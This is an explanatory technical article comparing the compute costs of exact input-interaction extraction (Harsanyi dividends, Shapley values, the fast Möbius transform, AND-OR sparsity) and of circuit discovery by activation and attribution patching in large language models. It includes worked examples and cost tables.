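# The computational cost of extracting input interactions and of discovering circuits in large language models

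## What the two families of methods compute, and how to count their cost

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It produces its answers through billions of arithmetic operations that nobody designed individually, so a person who sees it answer "Paris" can't directly find out why. Researchers try to explain such outputs with two families of methods. Interaction methods blank out parts of the input text and calculate which words, and which combinations of words, drive the answer. Circuit methods search inside the network for the components that produce it. Both mostly work by changing something and running the model again, and in both the number of runs can become enormous. The compute a method needs largely determines whether it is practical for long texts or the largest models.

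A prompt is the text a user supplies. Software splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which these lists pass through a stack of layers. The list at each position between layers is called the residual stream, and its length is the model's width. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its results back in two steps. First, several attention heads working in parallel move information from earlier positions to later ones. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of artificial neurons, transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. One pass through all the layers is called a forward pass. The numbers computed along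 the way are activations, and the fixed numbers that the layers multiply them by are the parameters, or weights.

### Masking the input

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a competent model continues with "Paris". An interaction method first divides the prompt, or the part of it under study, into n input variables, such as tokens, words, phrases or sentences, each of which it will mask as a unit. It masks a variable by replacing it with something neutral, which produces a masked sample. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, replace the embeddings of all the tokens in a phrase with a fixed baseline embedding that represents "no information".

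The method uses a single number from each run, the value function v(S), where S is the set of input variables left unmasked. Zhang and colleagues use the log-odds of the next token, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives the token under study. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of 3 to about 95%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds of "Paris" are −6 when both "Eiffel" and "Tower" are masked, −1 when only "Eiffel" is visible, −4 when only "Tower" is visible, and 3 when both are. "Eiffel" alone adds 5 and "Tower" alone adds 2, yet the two together add 9. The missing 2 is their interaction, the part of the output that appears only when both words are present:

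I({Eiffel, Tower}) = v({Eiffel, Tower}) − v({Eiffel}) − v({Tower}) + v(∅) = 3 + 1 + 4 − 6 = 2.

This interaction has order 2 because it involves two input variables. Larger sets of variables also have interactions, and computing all of them exactly takes one run for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets S. For the same model and prompt, the interactions can also change with the baseline embedding used in the masked positions and the output number the researcher reads.

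The number of runs an exact method needs depends on n, the number of input variables, which can differ from the number of tokens in the prompt. For their language-model experiments, Zhang and colleagues picked ten words or phrases per prompt by hand, so n was 10 regardless of the prompt's length. The compute for each run depends on the number of tokens, and masking doesn't reduce it because a masked token still occupies its place.

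### Patching the inside of the model

Circuit methods first represent the model as a computational graph. Its nodes are components, and an edge joins two components wherever the output of one can enter the input of the other. The graph has many edges because every component adds its output to the shared residual stream, so a head in layer 2 feeds directly into layer 30 as well as layer 3. The researcher chooses how finely to divide the model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes graphs in which a node may be a whole attention head or MLP, a single neuron, or one component at one token position.

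A circuit is a small part of this graph, enough to reproduce a given behaviour. For example, GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. Conmy and colleagues ran an automated search for the circuit behind this behaviour, which kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in their graph of the model.

Activation patching is the basic test of whether a component belongs in a circuit. It uses two prompts that differ in a controlled way, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes it as three runs. The model first processes the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", while the software saves its activations. It then processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and the probability of "Paris" falls. In the third run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again,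 but the software overwrites one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run. If the probability of "Paris" recovers, that component carries information that matters for the answer. The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest.

Patching can also paste corrupted activations into the clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this noising, which finds what breaks the behaviour, and calls pasting clean activations into the corrupted run denoising, which finds what restores it. The two can give different results. If two heads do the same job, corrupting either one may change little, although restoring either one would bring the answer back. Results also depend on the choice of corrupted prompt and output number, much as interactions depend on the baseline.

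### Two questions about the same output

Masking is used to find which combinations of inputs matter, and patching to find which internal parts produce the output. We cannot tell from an interaction between "Eiffel" and "Tower" which heads combine the two words, or from a circuit of heads which word combinations it responds to.

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has done much of the work on interactions as defined above. A second group, which publishes on Berkeley's AI research blog, focuses on finding the strong interactions with few runs. Circuit research is spread across universities and companies. Google DeepMind has worked on approximations to patching that take less compute. Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which trace influence among learned internal features on a single prompt. It released the method as open-source software in a project with the research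 group Decode Research (Anthropic, 2025).

The Shanghai group thinks that interactions may be the more fundamental description. It argues that the whole network encodes each interaction, and that interactions transfer between samples and between models in a way that individual neurons do not. Interactions do transfer between models, but this is little evidence about their circuits. Interactions depend only on the outputs v(S), so two models that give the same outputs on the same masked samples have the same interactions, whatever happens inside them.

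The computational costs of the two families can be compared because both rely on the same basic operation. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a Berkeley blog post, treats both as ablation, which means removing something, running the model and seeing what changes. The post applies one search algorithm to words in a prompt and to attention heads in a network. In both cases, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of words or heads, and every ablation requires a run of the model.

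### The price of one run

Nearly all the arithmetic in a forward pass consists of multiplying activations by weights. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives a rule that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many alternative MLPs, so only the parameters that process a token add to its compute. Attention adds a second term, because the model compares each token with every earlier one. For a whole prompt, this term is about 2 × layers × width × tokens².

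The running example is a model with 8 billion parameters and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's description of its open-weight models, includes a typical model of this size, with 32 layers, a width of 4,096, 32 attention heads per layer and 14,336 MLP neurons per layer. The first term is then 2 × 8 billion × 1,000, or 16 trillion operations. The second, the attention term, is 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 1,000², or about 0.26 trillion, less than 2% of the total. One run therefore takes about 16.3 trillion operations. This figure is slightly too high, because only about 7 billion of the parameters are in the layers, and most of the rest convert tokens into numbers and back. A processor that sustained 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for a data-centre GPU, would finish in 0.04 seconds. With a prompt ten times as long, the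 first term would rise to 160 trillion operations and the attention term to 26 trillion.

A forward-pass equivalent is the computation needed to run the model once over the prompt. This common unit lets us compare masking and patching methods without reference to specific hardware.

Some circuit methods use gradients, which measure how much the output would change for a tiny change in each activation. A backward pass computes them for all activations together, working from the output back to the input. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains that where the forward pass multiplies activations by a weight matrix, the backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient by the transpose of that matrix to get the gradient for the activations. The two multiplications take the same amount of computation. Training also needs the gradient for the weights, which takes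 another multiplication of the same size, so the usual estimate for a training step is that the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, breaks down the computation the same way.

Explaining a model doesn't change its weights, so most gradient-based circuit methods can skip computing weight gradients, and their backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass. Attention takes more. *FlashAttention-3* (2024), which describes a fast implementation of attention, puts the computation for its backward pass at 2.5 times that of its forward pass, partly because the software recomputes some values instead of storing them. This makes little difference to the total at 1,000 tokens. Some methods do need the weight gradients. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks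 components by them, and therefore needs a full training-style backward pass.

| Computation in the running example | Operations (trillions) | Forward-pass equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | 16.3 | 1 |
| Backward pass for activations only | 16.7 | about 1 |
| Extra work for weight gradients | 16 | about 1 |
| All masked samples of ten input variables | 16,700 | 1,024 |
| Patching every attention head once | 16,700 | 1,026 |

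Operation counts predict running times reasonably well, at least where someone has compared the two. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) expected a correction made of one forward and two backward passes to take three times as long as a single backward pass, and they measured 2.8 times as long on a model with 410 million parameters.

### From one run to the whole bill

The price of a run is one of four costs. The others are the number of runs, the one-off cost of anything that a researcher must train or measure beforehand, and the work of storing and reading the result. For compute alone, the cost per explained prompt is

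(number of runs × price of a run) + (one-off cost ÷ number of prompts explained).

The total computation usually depends mostly on the number of runs. The last two rows of the table happen to have nearly equal counts: ten input variables have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and patching 32 layers of 32 heads takes 1,024 runs, plus the clean and corrupted runs. Either job would take about 42 seconds on the GPU described above. But an eleventh input variable would double the first count, whereas a thirty-third layer would add only 32 runs to the second. Patching takes much longer when the researcher divides the model into smaller parts. The example model has 458,752 MLP neurons, and patching each one separately at each of the 1,000 token positions would take about seven months on the same GPU. *AtP* (2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, reports that state-of-the-art models may have billions of nodes.

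Some methods save compute by running the model fewer times, which introduces some error. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these patches with two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, or three forward-pass equivalents. These estimates can be far from the measured effects. A low count is therefore not very informative without the method's faithfulness, meaning how closely its explanation reproduces the model's behavior under masking or patching.

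A run can also take less compute than a full forward pass. A patch in layer 20 leaves the first 19 layers unchanged, so software that has saved their activations can start at layer 20. When the patches are spread evenly over the layers, this at most halves the total compute, and it does not reduce the number of runs, which can be exponential.

One-off computation matters less the more often a method is used. Attribution graphs require a trained replacement for the model's MLPs, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, acknowledge that this takes significant compute up front, which savings in later use must offset. The same applies to smaller one-off computations. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measure some patches exactly on a few prompts and use the errors they find to correct the low-compute estimates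 on later prompts of the same task. They project that the savings will offset the compute used for the exact measurements within a few thousand prompts, so the correction would not save compute for someone who wants to explain a single answer.

A backward pass needs the activations of the forward pass, so these take up memory while the method runs. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates about 20 stored values per token, layer and unit of width, which comes to about 5 gigabytes for the running example at two bytes per value. The weights take another 16 gigabytes at the same precision.

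A person then has to read the result. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports that an input usually yields 50 to 150 interactions, few enough for a person to go through. An attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune theirs, typically removing nine in ten nodes, which loses a fifth of the behaviour explained. They are still often left with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Presenting this work to a general audience, Anthropic estimated the human effort at a few hours per prompt, for prompts of only tens of words.

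## Exact Shapley values and interactions need every subset of the input

Interaction methods calculate two quantities, the Harsanyi dividend and the Shapley value, whose definitions require all 2ⁿ masked samples. Both come from cooperative game theory, which studies how players can divide what they earn together. Here the players are the input variables, and the earnings are the model's output v(S).

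### The Harsanyi dividend

The Harsanyi dividend extends the interaction between "Eiffel" and "Tower" to sets of any size. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016), in *The proportional Shapley value and an application*, trace it to a 1959 paper by the economist John Harsanyi. They define it step by step: start with v(S), subtract the dividends of all the smaller sets inside S, and whatever remains is the dividend of S. Writing out all these subtractions gives a direct formula:

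I(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T),

where |S| is the number of variables in S. An output gets a plus sign if T lacks an even number of the variables in S, and a minus sign if it lacks an odd number. The sum includes S itself and the empty set, so it has 2^|S| terms.

Take a model that rates how positive the phrase "not very good" is, with each word as an input variable and invented outputs.

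| Unmasked words | Output v | Calculation | Dividend I |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | −1 − 0 | −1 |
| very | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| good | 3 | 3 − 0 | 3 |
| not, very | −1 | −1 − (−1) − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| not, good | −2 | −2 − (−1) − 3 + 0 | −4 |
| very, good | 4 | 4 − 0 − 3 + 0 | 1 |
| not, very, good | 0 | 0 − (−1) − (−2) − 4 + (−1) + 0 + 3 − 0 | 1 |

"Good" adds 3 on its own, and "very" strengthens it by 1. "Not" and "good" together subtract 4, which is the effect of negation. The single words and pairs add up to −1, but the model's output for the whole phrase is 0, so the three words together have a dividend of 1.

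The output v(S) for any set S is the sum of the dividends I(T) over all subsets T of S. For "not good", that is −1 + 3 − 4 = −2. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, call this the universal matching property and use it to argue that interactions explain a network faithfully. But the property holds for any list of 2ⁿ numbers, including random ones, so it isn't evidence of how a model works. Sparsity is more informative, because interactions computed from a random list would not be sparse. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found that the strongest 3–5% of interactions could reproduce a language model's outputs on all the masked samples with little error.

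### The Shapley value

The Shapley value gives each input variable a single number. To compute it, one starts with every variable masked, unmasks them one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. A variable's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders, of which there are six for a three-word input.

| Order of unmasking | Change from "not" | Change from "very" | Change from "good" |
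|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| not, good, very | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| very, not, good | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| very, good, not | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| good, not, very | −5 | 2 | 3 |
| good, very, not | −4 | 1 | 3 |
| **Average** | **−2.67** | **0.83** | **1.83** |

Ten variables have 3.6 million orders, but many orders share the same steps. Grouping these gives the usual formula for the Shapley value of variable i:

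φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i.

The dividends give the same values by a shorter route. A dividend enters the output only when the last member of its set becomes visible. In the order "good, very, not", the −4 from "not" and "good" arrives with "not", so "not" gets all of it. Over all orders, each member of a set comes last equally often, so each gets an equal share of the dividend:

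φ(i) = sum of I(S) ÷ |S| over all sets S that contain i.

For the three words, this gives:

- not: −1 + 0/2 − 4/2 + 1/3 = −2.67
- very: 0 + 0/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83
- good: 3 − 4/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83

The three values add up to 0, the difference between the output for the whole phrase and the output with everything masked.

Going from dividends to Shapley values loses information. The −2.67 for "not" combines the word's own effect with half of the negation effect, and the other half lowers the score of "good". A reader therefore can't tell from the three Shapley values that "not" reverses "good". Shapley values split each dividend equally, but other rules are possible. Béal and colleagues study one that divides it in proportion to what each player produces alone. Anyone who has the dividends can apply any such rule without running the model again.

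### Why no subset can be left out

The dividend of the full set uses all 2ⁿ outputs, each multiplied by +1 or −1. The Shapley formula also uses all of them, even for a single variable, because it compares every set without that variable to the same set with it.

Any exact algorithm that only has access to the model's outputs must evaluate every subset. The argument for this comes from *Local Shapley* (2026), a paper about the value of individual training examples, but it also applies to input variables. Suppose an algorithm skips one set, A, and a second model has the same outputs as the first except on A, where its output is higher by 1. The algorithm receives the same numbers from both models, so it must return the same answer for both. That answer is wrong for at least one of them, because the dividend of the full set differs by 1 between the models and every Shapley value differs slightly.

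This argument applies to exact algorithms that must work for any model and don't read its weights. Algorithms that rely on sparsity or accept an approximate answer can use fewer runs. Complexity theorists have separate hardness proofs for algorithms that read the weights.

The table shows how much computation the running example takes, at 0.04 seconds per run. The last column shows the amount of arithmetic needed to turn the runs' outputs into dividends.

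| Input variables n | Model runs 2ⁿ | Time on one GPU | Subtractions after the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 42 seconds | 5,120 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 hours | 10 million |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 1.4 years | 16 billion |
| 100 | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10²¹ years | 6.3 × 10³¹ |

The runs are independent, so they can be split across many GPUs, but using a thousand times as many GPUs adds only about ten variables in the same amount of time. A thousand GPUs would finish the runs for 30 variables in about 12 hours, but would need 1.4 years for 40 variables.

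These counts assume one run per masked sample, which is true when a fixed baseline replaces the masked variables. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes another common choice, which defines v(S) as the average output over many possible replacements. With 100 replacements per masked sample, ten variables would take 102,400 runs.

### The arithmetic after the runs

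Applying the dividend formula to each set S separately involves 3ⁿ terms in total, because each of the n variables can be outside S, in S but not in its subset T, or in both. *A Fast Algorithm for Subspace Convolution* (Perles and Weinstein, 2026) gives this count for sums over subsets in general.

The fast Möbius transform does the same job with far fewer operations by reusing intermediate results. Björklund, Husfeldt and colleagues, in *Fourier Meets Möbius*, set out the procedure, which makes one pass through the list of outputs for each variable:

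1. Write down v(S) for every set S.
2. Choose a variable. For every set that contains it, subtract the current entry for the same set without that variable.
3. Repeat step 2 for each remaining variable, using the updated entries.

In the example, the entry for all three words starts at 0. The pass for "not" subtracts the 4 for "very good", leaving −4. It also subtracts the 3 for "good" from the −2 for "not good", leaving −5. The pass for "very" then subtracts this −5 from −4, leaving 1. The pass for "good" subtracts the entry for "not very", which is 0 by then, so the final value is 1, as in the first table.

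Each pass changes half of the entries, so the transform takes n × 2ⁿ ÷ 2 subtractions. That is 12 for three words and about 10 million for twenty variables, for which the direct formula has 3.5 billion terms.

This large saving barely reduces the total computation, because a single forward pass in the running example takes 16.3 trillion operations. For 20 variables, the direct formula takes a tiny fraction of the computation of one forward pass. For 30 variables, it takes about as much as 13 passes, while obtaining the outputs takes more than a billion. Faster arithmetic therefore can't make exact interactions practical for long inputs. Memory also becomes a problem, because at four bytes per output, the list of outputs takes 4.3 gigabytes for 30 variables and 4.4 terabytes for 40.

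### Limiting the order

The dividend of a small set takes few runs to compute, however long the prompt is. The interaction between two given words requires four outputs, and the interaction among three requires eight. A researcher who already suspects a particular small combination can therefore check it with little computation.

Finding the combinations that interact is difficult because calculating every interaction up to order d requires one run for each set of at most d variables. For n variables, there are roughly nᵈ ÷ d! such sets, which is far fewer than 2ⁿ for long inputs but still a large number.

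| Input variables n | Runs up to order 2 | Up to order 3 | Up to order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 211 | 1,351 | 6,196 |
| 100 | 5,051 | 166,751 | 4.1 million |
| 1,000 | 500,501 | 167 million | 41.6 billion |

For 100 variables, running the model on all pairs takes about three and a half minutes on the GPU in the running example, and running it on all sets of up to four variables takes about two days. For 1,000 variables, all sets of up to three take 79 days. Doubling the number of variables multiplies the number of runs by about four for pairs, eight for sets of up to three, and sixteen for sets of up to four.

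Some methods fit a surrogate with one coefficient for every possible interaction up to order d. They can use fewer runs than there are interactions, but they still have to list all the interactions. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) write in *SPEX* that this limits existing methods for measuring interactions to about 20 input variables.

Leaving out higher-order interactions is safe only if they are close to zero. Ren and colleagues measured interactions in three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, and found that the high-order ones were usually close to zero. They argue that an interaction among 100 variables would vanish if any one of them were masked, and that models rarely learn such elaborate patterns. They acknowledge exceptions.

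Even a simple rule can produce strong high-order dividends when words are redundant. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a film review that contains both "boring" and "disappointing", where either word is enough to make the review negative. Suppose ten words work this way, so that the output is 1 if at least one is visible and 0 otherwise. Each word then has a dividend of 1, each pair −1 and each triple 1, with the sign alternating up to order 10, so all 1,023 non-empty sets have dividends of the same size. Adding only the dividends of single words and pairs gives 10 − 45 = −35 for the whole input, when the true output is 1. Including the triples gives 85. The Shanghai group's AND-OR extraction counts such effects separately, which shortens the list of interactions.

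The same problem arises when the players are parts of a model. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) ranks the 12 attention heads in each layer of GPT-2 by approximate Shapley values, using only single heads and pairs to avoid evaluating all 4,096 subsets. In the first layer, the reported pair dividends are between 5.4 and 6.2, and the only reported triple dividend is nearly as large, at about −5.4. Each head belongs to 11 pairs but 55 triples. If the other triples are of similar size, the omitted terms outweigh the pairs, even though each head is credited with only a third of a triple's dividend. The paper's formula for pairs also has the opposite sign to its general definition, but this doesn't affect the comparison of sizes.

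Low-order dividends may also be weak evidence of how a model uses a long prompt. With 100 variables and a limit of order 3, every run masks at least 97 variables, so the model responds to almost blank text rather than the full prompt.

### Noise grows with the order

Even where 2ⁿ runs are affordable, small errors in the outputs can ruin the high-order dividends. Suppose each output has an independent random error with variance s². The dividend of k variables adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs. Subtracting an output contributes as much variance as adding it, because squaring removes the minus sign. The variances therefore add up:

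variance of I(S) = 2ᵏ × s².

Chen and colleagues prove this result, and *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) derives the same growth. The standard deviation, or typical error, is the square root of the variance, so it doubles with every two variables added. It is 2s at order 2, about 5.7s at order 5, 32s at order 10 and 1,024s at order 20.

Suppose the typical error in an output is 0.01 and the strongest interaction is 4. Ren and colleagues count an interaction as salient if it exceeds 5% of the strongest, or 0.2 in this case. The typical error in an interaction of order 10 is 0.32. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an interaction of that order whose true value is zero would pass the threshold more than half the time. An input of 20 variables has 184,756 sets of order 10, so noise alone could produce nearly 100,000 apparently salient interactions.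 At order 5, the typical error is 0.057, and fewer than one in a thousand interactions whose true value is zero would pass.

Shapley values are much more robust to noise. With ten variables and the same noise, the typical error in a Shapley value is about 0.2s, smaller than the error in a single output, because each Shapley value is an average over many changes in the output and most of the noise cancels. The order-10 dividend computed from the same 1,024 runs has a typical error about 150 times as large.

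Noise can come from rounding, especially because language models often run at low precision to save time. It can also come from variation in the data that doesn't matter to the task. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023), which makes the same argument about variance, mentions small changes in texture and shape in images.

In language models, trivial changes to a prompt's wording can change the interactions. Qin and colleagues tested changes such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". In a multiple-choice question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across 50 open-source models, high-order interactions tended to be the most sensitive. Most of the salient interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the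 same.

These results fit the 2ᵏ rule but don't confirm it, because changing the prompt doesn't cause independent errors. If the new wording raised every output by the same amount, that amount would cancel out of every dividend except that of the empty set. Qin and colleagues also divide each change by the interaction's average size before and after, so the same absolute change counts for more in a weak interaction. Chen and colleagues offer some further evidence. They compared pairs of models trained for the same task and found that the two models were more likely to share low-order interactions than high-order ones.

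Repeating the runs can reduce random errors, but it takes a lot of compute. Averaging m independent measurements divides the variance by m. Bringing the error in an order-10 dividend down to that of a single output would require measuring each of the 1,024 outputs 1,024 times, or about a million runs. For a dividend of order n, this raises the number of runs from 2ⁿ to 4ⁿ. Repetition doesn't reduce rounding errors that are identical every time.

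Kang and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that was meant to avoid the 2ⁿ runs by using the sparsity of Harsanyi dividends to find the strong ones from fewer masked samples. It failed in practice because the dividends amplified the noise. Kang and colleagues instead used the Fourier transform, which also breaks the output into contributions from sets of variables but doesn't amplify noise in this way.

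## How the Shanghai Jiao Tong group applies exact interactions to language models

The Shanghai group calculates exact interactions in language models by keeping the number of input variables near ten. Ten variables require 1,024 runs, which is feasible for small and medium-sized models. The group has tested models of up to 14 billion parameters. Its papers from June and August 2026 use nearly the same procedure.

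### From a prompt to a list of interactions

The June paper, *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, describes the steps in detail:

1. Discard words with little meaning of their own, such as articles and prepositions, and pick ten of the remaining words at random as input variables. All other words stay visible in every run, as a fixed background.
2. Run the model on all 1,024 masked samples and record the log-odds of the next token under study.
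3. Split each output into an AND part and an OR part, and calculate the interactions in each part.
4. Adjust the split until the interactions are as sparse as possible.
5. Keep the interactions whose effects exceed a threshold.

An AND interaction is a Harsanyi dividend, which contributes only when all its words are visible. An OR interaction contributes when at least one of its words is visible, so it suits redundant words. One OR interaction can replace the 1,023 dividends that the ten redundant words produced in the previous section.

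For each set T of visible words, the procedure splits the output v(T) as follows:

v_and(T) = ½ × [v(T) − ε(T)] + γ(T)

v_or(T) = ½ × [v(T) − ε(T)] − γ(T)

The parameter γ(T) moves part of the output from one side to the other. The noise term ε(T) removes a small amount that sparse interactions can't account for, because small errors grow in high-order dividends. The AND interactions are the Harsanyi dividends calculated from v_and instead of v. The OR interactions are

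I_or(S) = −(sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v_or(N∖T)),

where N is the set of all ten chosen words and N∖T contains those outside T. The software searches for the 1,024 values of γ and 1,024 values of ε that minimise the sparsity penalty:

sum over all sets S of |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)|.

The size of each ε can be at most 1% of the difference between v(N) and v(∅). Minimizing the sum of absolute values favours a few strong effects over many weak ones.

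The penalty is needed because every choice of γ reproduces the outputs equally well. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a function of five yes-or-no inputs, which they write either as six AND interactions or as three AND interactions and one OR interaction. Every effect has size 1, so the penalty is 6 for the first version and 4 for the second, and the procedure selects the second.

### The cost per prompt

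The procedure takes 1,024 forward-pass equivalents per prompt and needs no one-off computation. In the running example, that is 42 seconds on one GPU. Learning γ and ε with the fast Möbius transform would take less than 1% of the computation of one forward pass, even with a million rounds of adjustment. However, the group runs this step on ordinary processors, where it usually takes 30 to 60 seconds per prompt.

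On the short prompts that the group tests, the learning step probably takes longer than running the model. Chen and colleagues report 45 seconds per prompt for a pair of small BERT models and 47 seconds for the much larger LLaMA and OPT-1.3B. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a prompt of 30 words, or about 40 tokens, all 1,024 runs would take 1.4 seconds on the GPU in the running example. The published times are therefore a poor guide to how long the method takes on long prompts.

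Explaining a different candidate for the next token takes no new runs, because each run gives the probabilities of all tokens. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks interactions during supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. Because this training changes the model's weights, each stage examined requires another 1,024 runs per prompt.

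The group has occasionally used more than ten variables. Chen and colleagues treated every token in 15-token sentences as a variable, which takes 32,768 runs per sentence, but on the smaller BERT model. In an experiment on images, Zhang and colleagues merged 25 blocks into 13 because 2²⁵ runs, about 34 million, were too many.

### How few interactions reproduce the outputs

The August paper, by Zhang and colleagues, tests language models on 100 sentences about subjects such as economic policy and public health. The models include Qwen2.5 in sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4. Ten variables allow 1,024 AND interactions and 1,024 OR interactions. Across all the models tested, including image classifiers, the average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1. Larger language models did not have noticeably more or fewer salient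 interactions than smaller ones.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the 100 strongest interactions and used them to reproduce the outputs on all the masked samples. These interactions accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the outputs (R² = 0.997). The June study counted 50 to 150 interactions per prompt across 16 models, also of up to 14 billion parameters, using 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia.

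The penalty favours sparse results, but it could not compress 1,024 unrelated numbers this well, so the high R² is evidence of real structure in the outputs. Because the same 1,024 outputs are used for both fitting and testing, R² measures how well the interactions summarise runs already made. It doesn't measure whether an explanation based on fewer runs could predict the rest.

### When sparsity should be expected

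Ren and colleagues proved a theorem that limits the number of salient interactions under three conditions:

- **Limited order:** interactions above some order have no effect.
- **Monotonicity:** the average output over all masked samples with k visible variables never falls as k increases.
- **Gradual decline:** the average output doesn't drop too sharply as more variables are masked. If u(k) is the average output with k visible variables, minus the output with everything masked, then u(j) must be at least (j/k)ᵖ × u(k) whenever j is smaller than k. The constant p was around 0.9 to 1.5 in the language models they tested.

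They checked monotonicity on 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each. The table shows how often it held and how many of the 1,024 possible dividends were salient.

| Model | Sentences that met monotonicity | Salient interactions when met | Salient interactions when not met | Average upper limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 43 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 80 | 293 |
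| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 66 | 184 |

Interactions were sparse even where monotonicity failed, so monotonicity isn't necessary for sparsity. Ren and colleagues set the limit on order at nine, which excluded only the interaction among all ten words, so the limit had little effect in this test.

The August paper replaces the conditions on order and gradual decline with smoothness. If a(k) is the average output with k visible variables, smoothness requires

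|a(k + 2) − 2a(k + 1) + a(k)| ≤ C/n

for some constant C. In other words, the average gain from revealing one more variable can't change abruptly. Zhang and colleagues report that monotonicity and smoothness hold for the majority of input samples.

Both versions of the theorem depend on averages, which can hide interactions that cancel. If half of all pairs had an interaction of +1 and the other half −1, the averages would be the same as if no pair interacted at all. The theorem therefore needs another quantity, η, which measures how much of the interactions' total strength remains after positive and negative effects of the same order cancel. The limit on the number of salient interactions in the August paper is

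M ÷ (η × tolerance).

M is the smallest total effect, added up order by order, that can reproduce the average outputs to within the tolerance. A smaller η gives a weaker limit. In the language models, η averaged 0.376 and exceeded 0.1 for 96.6% of samples. But Zhang and colleagues measured η from interactions they had already extracted rather than deriving it from the two conditions, so the conditions alone don't guarantee a short list.

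Some tasks should not produce sparse interactions. Ren and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a binary sequence contains an odd number of 1s. Every digit matters, and revealing another digit can reverse the answer.

### What sparsity saves

Sparsity makes the explanation short enough to read, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs in this procedure, because the software needs all 1,024 outputs to determine which effects are close to zero. The theorem doesn't allow any runs to be skipped either, because it limits the number of strong interactions without identifying them.

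In the June paper, the group says that it did not include larger models because its computing resources were limited, and that long prompts take a lot of computation to analyse. It suggests that algorithms that exploit sparsity during the search, such as SPEX, could handle longer inputs, though its own experiments still run the model on every subset.

### The choice of words and the fixed background

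There are 184,756 ways to choose ten input variables from a prompt with 20 meaningful words, and each choice can give different interactions. The interactions also depend on the words left in the background. In the previous section's example, "not very good", the dividend of "not" was −1, and that of "not" and "good" together was −4. Suppose the researcher chooses only "not" and "very" as input variables and leaves "good" visible in every run. The outputs are then 3 with both chosen words masked, −2 with only "not" unmasked, 4 with only "very" unmasked and 0 with both unmasked. The dividend of "not" is now −2 − 3 = −5, because it includes the −4 from the word's interaction with "good".

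In general, if B stands for a set of background words, the dividend the researcher obtains is

I_fixed(S) = sum over all sets B of background words, including the empty set, of I(S ∪ B).

An effect that appears to belong to a single word can therefore come from a complex pattern involving dozens of background words. The finding that most strong interactions have low order holds for the ten chosen words given the rest of the prompt, but the full prompt could contain many more high-order interactions.

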